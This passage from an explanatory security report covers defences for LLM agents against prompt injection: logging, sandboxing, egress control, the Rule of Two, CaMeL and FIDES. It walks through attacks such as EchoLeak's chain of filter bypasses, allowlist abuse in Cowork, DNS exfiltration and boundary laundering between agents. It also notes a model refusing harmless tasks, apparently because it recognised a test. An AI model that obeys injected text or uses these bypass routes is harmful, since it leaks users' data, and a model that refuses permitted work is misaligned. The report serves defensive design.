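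If the assistant had instead saved the supplier's instruction as a memory three weeks earlier, the trace for this request would show only that it retrieved the poisoned memory. The investigator would need the earlier trace's identifier to follow the memory back to the email, so the harness should store that identifier with each memory it saves.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

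Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, signatures or stored prompts. Racioppi argues that the decisive property under the article is a company's ability to show that its logs are complete and unaltered. Being able to show this would make the logs better evidence, but the article's wording doesn't require it.

Nobody has to comply with Article 12 yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex applies the article from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment and credit assessment, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The purchasing assistant is therefore probably not a high-risk system, but the same software probably would be if the company used it to rank job applicants. For most systems already in use on the relevant date, the requirements apply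 only if the design changes significantly afterwards.

Organisations that use a high-risk system must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains. That duty starts on the same dates.

### The risk of keeping prompts

The prompt log was the most useful to the investigator, but it is also the riskiest to keep. A year of saved prompts would put contract clauses, private mail and everything employees typed in one place. Anyone with access to the log can read text that the document search's permission filter would have withheld from them. EU data protection law requires companies to show that they comply, which is a reason to keep records, but it also requires them to limit the personal data they hold.

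Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing a name from an old entry breaks the chain. A company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text after, say, 90 days without breaking the chain. Racioppi proposes this for sensitive arguments in tool calls.

A hash hides a text only if the text is hard to guess. Wang and Tian point out that someone who has narrowed a prompt down to two candidates, and knows the rest of the hashed data, can hash both and see which one matches. An attacker can find a supplier's address even more easily, by hashing every address in the vendor register. Adding a secret random value to each text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company deletes that value along with the text.

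Deleting the text also limits later investigations. If the company had kept only a hash of each email the model read, the investigator could check whether an email still in the mailbox was one of them, but if someone had deleted the supplier's email, the investigator couldn't recover the paragraph that caused the leak from its hash.

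## How does isolating components limit the damage of a compromise?

Isolation limits how much can leak, while logs help an investigator find out afterwards what leaked. A team can work out in advance what an attacker who manipulates the company assistant could reach, without predicting what the attacker will write.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. According to Anthropic, better models and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance, but the possible damage keeps growing because companies give agents more access.

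### Working out the reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests three ways to measure how far a compromise can reach. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. For example, if a person must approve every outside message, an injected instruction to mail a contract produces an unsent draft. OpenAI warns that approval doesn't undo the agent's reading of the contract or block other ways for the data to leave.

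To find those ways out, a team can list every component with what it may read, what it may change and where it may send. For theft, each pair of a data store and an outbound channel is one route. Suppose the company assistant has grown to four stores (the mailbox, contracts, supplier quotes and delivery schedules) and three channels (email, a supplier portal and web requests). One agent with all of these offers 4 × 3 = 12 routes. The company could split it into three:

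| Agent | Stores | Outbound channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Contracts, quotes | None | 0 |
| Mail | Mailbox | Email | 1 |
| Ordering | Delivery schedules | Supplier portal, web requests | 2 |

Three routes are left, and none starts from the contracts or the quotes. The count gives every route equal weight, although some matter more than others. The mailbox probably holds more secrets than the delivery schedules, and may well contain a contract that someone attached to an email.

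The saving also depends on limiting the data that agents pass to each other. If the contracts agent can send text to the mail agent, contracts and quotes can both leave by email, and the number of routes rises to five. If all three agents can exchange anything, all 12 routes return. A link from the ordering agent to the contracts agent adds no route for theft, because the contracts agent can't send data out, but an injected instruction could pass through the link and affect that agent's answers. Willison describes an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity in which a poisoned web page got the agent to collect credentials and send them out through a browser subagent.

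Data can leak through tools that don't look like communication channels. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the coding agent Devin, which had a tool for making a local test server public. An injected instruction made Devin start a server that exposed its entire file system and then publish it with that tool, so the attacker needed only the address to reach the files.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

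Isolation has to come from the environment where a harness and its tools run. As OpenAI points out, a harness doesn't isolate anything by itself.

In Claude Code's process sandbox, the operating system lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but denies network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why it restricts both. Without network limits, the agent could send out any secret key it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing certain files, and then gain network access.

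A container gives a program its own file system, but usually shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. On claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container with gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The file system lasts for one session, so an attacker can't leave a file there for the next session.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over everything inside it still has to break the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, to reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because the typical user can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user picked and a settings folder.

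Anthropic has since moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The agent's main loop now runs outside, because any fault in starting the virtual machine used to make Cowork unusable. Anthropic reports that this has little effect on security, since the code the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need other programs on the computer. This second change probably matters more for how far a compromise can reach, because a compromised MCP server on the host could do whatever the user's account allows. A team should therefore list it as a separate component.

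Sandboxes also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. That is a gain in convenience, but Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions instead of the user, is now the default on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Willison. By Anthropic's figures, it lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic describes it as one layer to use inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

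Stronger isolation can hide an attack from defenders. Corporate security software on an employee's computer can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A kernel sensor on the host would also miss this activity, because programs in the virtual machine make their requests to its own kernel.

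### Restricting where data can go

In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, it asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. These repeats used one prompt that had already worked, so they don't give a general failure rate. Claude's compliance is understandable because the request came from its own user. A block on outgoing connections, known as egress control, would have stopped the transfer regardless of how Claude responded to the request.

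Egress controls usually rely on a list of permitted destinations, but an attacker can still use a permitted destination. Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain both instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude then uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account, and the proxy let them through because the destination was on the list.

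Anthropic concluded that allowing connections to a destination allows every action that anyone can take there. Its fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. Similarly, allowing the company assistant to connect to a file-sharing site would let it upload files to any account on that site, including the supplier's.

A company's egress controls don't cover an agent that runs on someone else's servers. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find private data in a connected Gmail account and send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the data left from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and devices might have no record of it. The flaw was fixed in August 2025. Customers of such a service depend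 on the provider's egress controls and can mainly decide which accounts to connect.

Browser agents are especially hard to restrict because they have to visit unfamiliar sites. Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's data, but an agent acts with the user's logins on every site. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how the browser maker Brave attacked Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, hidden text on the page could make it fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

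Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent, argues for specialised agents with limits written in code. The company's agent completed about 85% of 53 web challenges, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. These results suggest the design is useful, but they don't measure how well its limits contain an attack.

### Credentials, sessions and customers

A sandbox helps much less if the agent inside it has a password that opens everything. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action. In the split assistant, the mail agent would have a credential for the mailbox only. An attacker who took over that agent couldn't open the contracts, even if the network allowed the connection.

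Claude Code's web version keeps the real GitHub credential out of the sandbox. To save its work to GitHub, the agent uses a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. The proxy checks that the agent is writing to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the project), then attaches the real credential.

Limiting a credential's scope so that it can't open the contracts stops an injected instruction from reading them. Making the credential expire in an hour doesn't, because the instruction takes only seconds to carry out. Expiry helps when an attacker takes the credential away to use later, as the LiteLLM attackers did with stolen Amazon credentials.

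Even a narrow credential can permit an action nobody authorised. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but the agent has committed the company to a new contract. OpenAI's answer is to require independent approval for new commitments.

Users also need separate sessions, each with its own history, workspace and credentials. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that one user could extract another user's session data in all four. The stakes are higher for a firm that sells an assistant to several customers, because one customer's data could reach a competitor.

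### Backups the agent can't reach

Counting the routes for stealing data doesn't account for its destruction. If injected text makes the assistant delete the contracts, the company can restore them from a backup, provided that the assistant can't delete the backup too. A separate account should therefore make the backups, and the assistant should have no credential for the place where they are stored. If the assistant can read the backups, they count as another data store within its reach. The company needs to keep older versions, because a backup made after an attacker has altered a contract will contain the alteration.

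As a related safeguard, Cowork lets a user share a folder in a mode where the agent can read and write files but not delete them. The agent can presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense, so older copies remain necessary. Backups don't help if a contract has already reached the supplier.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the external communication, but users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different makers. A single tool can also provide all three, as GitHub's MCP server did when it could read public posts that anyone might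 have written, read private code and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

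An agent that needs all three properties in one session should work under supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes deleting or changing things.

The company assistant reads untrusted mail, has access to private data and can send messages. Meta's example of an email agent suggests three fixes. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but this would shut out most suppliers. It could work without private data, but then it couldn't answer questions about contracts. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option is the practical one, but the list of trusted recipients has to be narrower than the vendor register, because the attacker in this case is in the register.

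An agent can also change properties partway through a session. Meta's example is an agent that first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any text injected during browsing stays in the prompt. If the agent could communicate again, the attacker's instructions could make it send out the private data.

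A common objection to these rules is that attacks have succeeded with only two of the properties. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two possible examples. In one, injected text made the coding agent Amp edit its own settings so that the attacker's commands would run on the developer's machine. In the other, "AI ClickFix", a web page led an agent that operates a computer to paste a malicious command into a terminal. Both attacks needed untrusted input and the ability to change something, but not private data or a way to send messages outside.

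The objection holds against the trifecta, which covers only theft. Whether it holds against the Rule of Two depends on how one reads property B. Meta could fairly reply that a developer's machine is a sensitive system, so all three properties were present. But on that reading, an agent lacks B only if it runs on something the company could throw away, and few useful agents do. Even for those agents, Meta's claim that an injection would have "no meaningful impact" seems too strong, because the agent could still send spam or attack other people's sites.

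The rule is better at exposing dangerous designs than at showing that a design is safe. The prompt that the Anthropic employee ran is a harder case for it. An agent that can read private files and use the network, but takes instructions only from its own user, seems to have only B and C. It still gave away the credentials, because the user had pasted in an attacker's text. Counting that text as untrustworthy input would mean that almost nothing a user types is safe to trust. Meta acknowledges that designs that follow the rule can fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

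### EchoLeak, barrier by barrier

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant much like the company's, answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through it, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

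The attacker only had to send an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says that, as far as the finders know, no administrator's setting could have prevented the theft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the barriers it got past:

| Step | Barrier | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email reaches the mailbox | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
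| An employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal data | None between outside and internal text | Everything went into one prompt |
| The model writes private data into a web address in its reply | A filter that removes outside links | The filter didn't recognise one way of writing a link |
| The employee's program loads an image from that address | A list of permitted domains | A permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |

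The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint that the email was the source of the problem.

The researchers could work on one barrier at a time and keep each solution, so they never had to get past all three by chance in a single attempt. The three barriers therefore gave less protection than if each had independently stopped 90% of attacks, which would let only one attack in 1,000 through.

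Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to get out. But data could leave through the program that displayed Copilot's answers, so a calculation of how far a compromise can reach has to include that program. According to Ravia, anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and the files it had retrieved.

Either of two separations would have stopped the theft. If Copilot had read outside email in a session with no internal data, the attacker would have had nothing worth stealing. That would be a serious loss for employees, who want such an assistant to do things like compare a supplier's email with a contract. Separating the answer from the internet would take less away from them. If the program that displays replies had not loaded anything from outside addresses or offered links to them, employees would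 have lost some pictures and links, which seems a minor drawback. This would have prevented the theft even if the attacker fully controlled the model, though the email could still have made the answer wrong.

Reddy and Gujral also argue that a hard separation inside the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak, but the method they describe leaves everything in one prompt. It wraps outside text in tags and tells the model not to obey that text. Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past spotlighting, a defence of this kind.

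Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, offer a general way to describe such chains. Their July 2026 survey distinguishes five boundaries:

- between the user and the agent
- between the agent and its tools
- between the agent's decisions and their execution
- between one agent and another
- between the whole system and its environment, such as web pages and incoming mail.

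Each boundary has a contract that limits the trust, authority, capability and state that may cross it. An email may enter the prompt as information, but it violates the contract if it gains the authority to give instructions. Jing and colleagues classify a failure by the first boundary it violates and treat later violations as spread. By that rule, EchoLeak began at the boundary with the environment and spread when the employee's program loaded the image.

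Finding the first boundary an attack crossed is a good way to learn where it started, but that boundary isn't always the best place for the fix. In EchoLeak, a defence at the first boundary had to judge what a paragraph meant, while a fixed rule on loading images could have stopped the theft at the last step. Jing and colleagues find that benchmarks are relatively mature for attacks by users and from the environment. Researchers have worked less systematically on checking execution, isolating agents from each other and recovering from corrupted memory.

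### Where isolation fails

An approved command can do more than the person who approved it intended. Claude Code once let its agent run a common network-testing command, harmless for its usual purpose, without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how injected text led the agent to use it to send out secrets, hidden in a domain name lookup. A rule that allows the command must also limit its arguments, and an egress control must cover name lookups as well as ordinary connections.

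Sandboxes can have flaws too. Anthropic reports that the widely used parts of its sandboxes, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, have held up, but its custom proxy let files through. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders also reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the project folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings. A team with little time for security review should probably spend it on the code it wrote to connect the standard parts.

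Different makers' sandboxes are hard to compare. In a comment on Anthropic's article *How we contain Claude across products*, published under the same title, Willison (2026) praises the article but complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge them.

Pirch and colleagues, working independently of the agents' makers, ran 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, and on three similar agents. The attacks came from malicious add-ons or from people who could message the agent. Each test started from a clean virtual machine, and sensors in the kernel checked whether the attack had its intended effect. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three tries. Five of the attacks were attempts to get past a sandbox, for instance by overwriting the agent's code or reading stored credentials.

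| Agent | Successful attacks, of those that applied | Successful attacks on the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default. The other three ran with one, although Pirch and colleagues had to turn on Nanobot's, which is also off by default. The sandboxes clearly helped against the attacks they were meant to stop. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security, but Nanobot, designed mainly to be small, did slightly better when each system is measured only on the attacks that applied to it.

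Two attacks worked on all four agents. One stole other users' data, and the other made the agent send messages to people it had no reason to contact. A sandbox may not prevent either attack. NemoClaw, for example, puts the whole agent in a sandbox, so two users' sessions share that sandbox with each other and with the messaging account the agent needs for its normal work.

All four agents also keep the results of every tool in one shared context, so even the output of a perfectly sandboxed tool can influence the next tool call. If the company assistant worked this way, the supplier's email would still be in the context when the model decided where to send the summary. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs, but they found no agent in their study that did so.

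## Can an agent process untrusted text without being steered by it?

Some researchers have designed agents in which the model that chooses actions never receives untrusted tool results. A separate model, which can't act, reads the supplier's email instead. Injected text then can't add an action to the agent's plan, however an attacker words it, but it can still corrupt the data inside a planned action. These agents also complete fewer tasks, and the protection can fail when one agent passes text to another.

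### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and developers should assume that an attacker may control it. A controller, which is ordinary code, moves data between them under variable names. A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

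1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. It has read neither the email nor the summary.

The privileged model must not see the summary, because an injected paragraph could make the quarantined model copy an instruction into it. Willison allows one exception, for answers such as "invoice" or "complaint" that code can check against a fixed list.

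Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a later feature lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also fails if the user pastes in an attacker's text, as the Anthropic employee did in the test described earlier.

### A plan written as a program

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that develops the dual-LLM pattern. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program before seeing any tool results (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A special interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy. For these checks, it tags every value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

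When the employee in purchasing asks about the late delivery, the program might be:

```
mail    = search_mail("late delivery", sender="supplier")
clauses = search_documents("penalty for late delivery")
summary = quarantined_model(
    "Summarise the delay and say if a penalty applies.",
    mail, clauses)
send_message(recipient="manager", body=summary)
```

The interpreter runs the search, stores the result in `mail`, and tags it as coming from the supplier. Its permitted readers are the people on the email, here the supplier and the employee. The injected paragraph is now inside `mail`, where the privileged model can't read it.

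**`clauses`.** These come from the company's document store, and purchasing staff and the manager may read them.

The quarantined model reads the email and the clauses and returns `summary`. It may follow instructions in the injected paragraph, but it can only return text. The interpreter tags the summary with both sources and restricts its readers to those who may read both inputs.

In the `send_message` call, the recipient comes from the employee's request, so it counts as trusted. The body contains untrusted text, which the policy can allow in the body but not in the recipient's address.

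The paragraph asking for the contract to go to an outside address has no effect, because no line of the program does that.

The last line could still fail for another reason. Only the employee may read both the email and the clauses, so a strict policy would block the message the employee asked for. The company could decide that colleagues may read each other's supplier mail, or the assistant could ask the employee each time. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, worries about both options because people find security policies hard to write and tend to approve everything if asked too often.

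### Changing the actions or changing the data

An attack on control flow changes which actions an agent takes. Keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model stops this, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting property control-flow integrity. An attack on data flow changes the data that the agent's actions use, but not the actions themselves.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to whoever wrote about the delay. The program has to get the address from the email:

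```
address = quarantined_model("Find the contact address.", mail)
send_message(recipient=address, body=schedule)
```

If the email causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the program sends the schedule to the attacker, even though it ran exactly as written. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in the dual-LLM pattern. The email doesn't need to contain an instruction. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker can supply a bank account number that ends up in a transfer the user requested, which a classifier that looks for instructions would not detect.

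Stopping this attack requires a data-flow policy. Because `address` came from `mail`, it carries the supplier's tag, and the policy can block the message or ask the employee to confirm the address. Tags that list permitted readers can also stop the earlier leak of a competitor's quote, because the supplier isn't permitted to read that quote.

An attacker may also be able to choose between actions already in the program. If the program claims a penalty when the supplier admits fault and otherwise closes the complaint, a false statement in the email can decide which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, and describes how a fake button on a screen could steer an agent that operates a computer in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count branch steering as a loss of control-flow integrity, because the user's request produced both branches.

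Neither separate models nor tags can verify that a summary is true. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent attacks whose only effect is misleading text.

### FIDES: labels without a complete plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System, developed by Microsoft researchers. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of permitted readers. Anything derived from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read text derived from both.

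FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to what it finds. When a tool returns an email, the privileged model can see any trusted fields, while the software replaces the untrusted ones with variable names. Before each tool call, code can apply two policies:

- A call with real consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data didn't influence it.
- A call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

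Sometimes the next step depends on the email. In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to check for a request, and the software restricts the answer to true or false. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The policy has to make an exception for the true-or-false answer because it came from untrusted text.

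On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. Hiding the untrusted text therefore wasn't necessary for security in this test, but it usually helped the agent complete more tasks once the checks were on:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
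|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zero result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. If it wrongly labels a source as trusted, the checks will let an attacker's text from that source influence actions.

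FIDES also doesn't track what someone could infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant writes to an outside lawyer only when a contract allows a penalty, the lawyer can learn something about the contract from even an empty message. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) with identifying a related gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets the recipient to the manager and changes it to the legal department if an email mentions a court. If the email doesn't mention one, the recipient remains the manager and can keep its trusted tag, even though the email's contents determined who receives the message.

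### When one protected agent calls another

The contracts, mail and ordering agents from the previous section still need to work together, usually under an orchestrator, an agent that gives tasks to the others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen when each agent runs CaMeL.

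They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The attack went through these steps:

1. The orchestrator's program asked the database agent for the applicants. The result, including the injected instruction, went into a variable.
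2. The program had the quarantined model summarise the result, and stored that in another variable.
3. The program called the notification agent with the text "Send this summary to Julie via Slack:" followed by the summary.
4. The notification agent treated the whole text as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the injected instruction and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker.

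The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs with and without the attack. Every agent followed its own plan, but part of the last agent's plan came from untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

None of the experiments used data-flow policies. A tag-based policy in the notification agent would probably not have helped, because the attacker's address and the applicants' data both arrived in a trusted request. A fixed list of permitted addresses would have stopped the email.

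Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this problem exists in every multi-agent system where one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. They assume that users can ask for any two calls in a row, with the second using the result of the first. If the agent with the tool can call another agent, some request will make it pass the text on as an instruction. If it can only be called by another agent, some request will make that agent receive the text and send it back in a second instruction. The proof doesn't show how common these requests are.

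Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that must change the plan of the agent that first retrieves the text. In another test, an injection tried to make a database agent open a private database and failed in all five trials.

### A separate channel for untrusted values

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. In the company assistant, the orchestrator would call the mail agent like this:

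```
mail_agent(
    message="Send the summary to the manager.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The mail agent's privileged model reads only `message`. Its program can fetch `summary` while running and pass it to the mail tool. The interpreter rejects the call if any part of `message` depends on a tool's output, so the system doesn't rely on the orchestrator to use the right channel. The tags stay attached to the variables, so the mail agent can also enforce a data-flow policy.

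To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents in each setting and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks per model against each version:

| Attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
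| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% average corresponds to about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All the successful attacks used boundary laundering, the same weakness as in the attack on the job applicants' data.

Successful attacks were rare because they require three conditions at once. The orchestrator must paste the untrusted text into an instruction, the agent that receives it must have a tool that serves the attacker's goal, and that agent's model must follow the instruction. The benchmark pairs every task with every injected goal in the same setting, so many attacks had little chance of meeting these conditions. In the constructed attack, the injected text asked for an email and reached the agent that could send one. An attacker who knows how a company's agents are connected can try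 to match the request to an agent's tools in the same way, so 0.2% is a poor estimate of that attacker's chances. The average also includes GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack even without CaMeL.

The 0.0% for multi-CaMeL is stronger evidence than a zero from a trained model, because it follows from a rule the interpreter enforces. The result depends on the interpreter tracking tags correctly, and multi-CaMeL inherits the gap described above. The result also provides little evidence about attacks on data flow. Without a data-flow policy, the tested system could still send a planned message to an address an attacker had supplied.

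### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also counted completed tasks when there was no attack. They used the divided AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks:

| Model | AgentDojo: no CaMeL | Separate | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Separate | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
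| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Fable 5's AgentDojo figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. When Peters-Gill and colleagues excluded refusals, it completed 91.1% of the remaining 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

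CaMeL itself usually causes more of the loss than the repair does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the total loss modest for the strongest models, which seems generous, since GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points on AgentDojo and Fable 5 lost about as many on AssetOpsBench. The strongest models generally lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

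Even some completed tasks may be of little use. In one, the user asked the assistant to look at two people's websites and send them feedback. Peters-Gill and colleagues present the multi-CaMeL run as a success, but the privileged model had written both messages into the program before any agent opened the sites. It praised the first site's "clean design" and the second's engaging posts. Summarising the supplier's email this way, without reading it, would be worse than refusing.

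### Tasks that can't be planned before reading

Most of the failures under both versions of CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. If the supplier's email says the new delivery date is in an attached file, an ordinary agent can open the file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model anticipated this and wrote a line of code for it. The plan can also continue when it should stop. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program that had called it continued.

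Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read tool results before choosing its actions. This was true of 5.0% of the office tasks and 10.0% of the travel tasks, compared with 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The user wants the text to steer the agent in these tasks, so a design that prevents all steering can't complete them unless the user approves the actions.

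The worst result is CaMeL's on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark designed to make agents change their plans as they work. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks with any model tested, and that no attack succeeded. The need to replan may not fully explain the failures, because *AutoDojo* classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. *AutoDojo* also didn't run its own test of CaMeL on the benchmark, because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each setting.

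### Use in products

FIDES has come closest to ordinary use. Microsoft announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers have to switch it on and label their data sources. A tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label the mail tool, the supplier's email will pass as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default.

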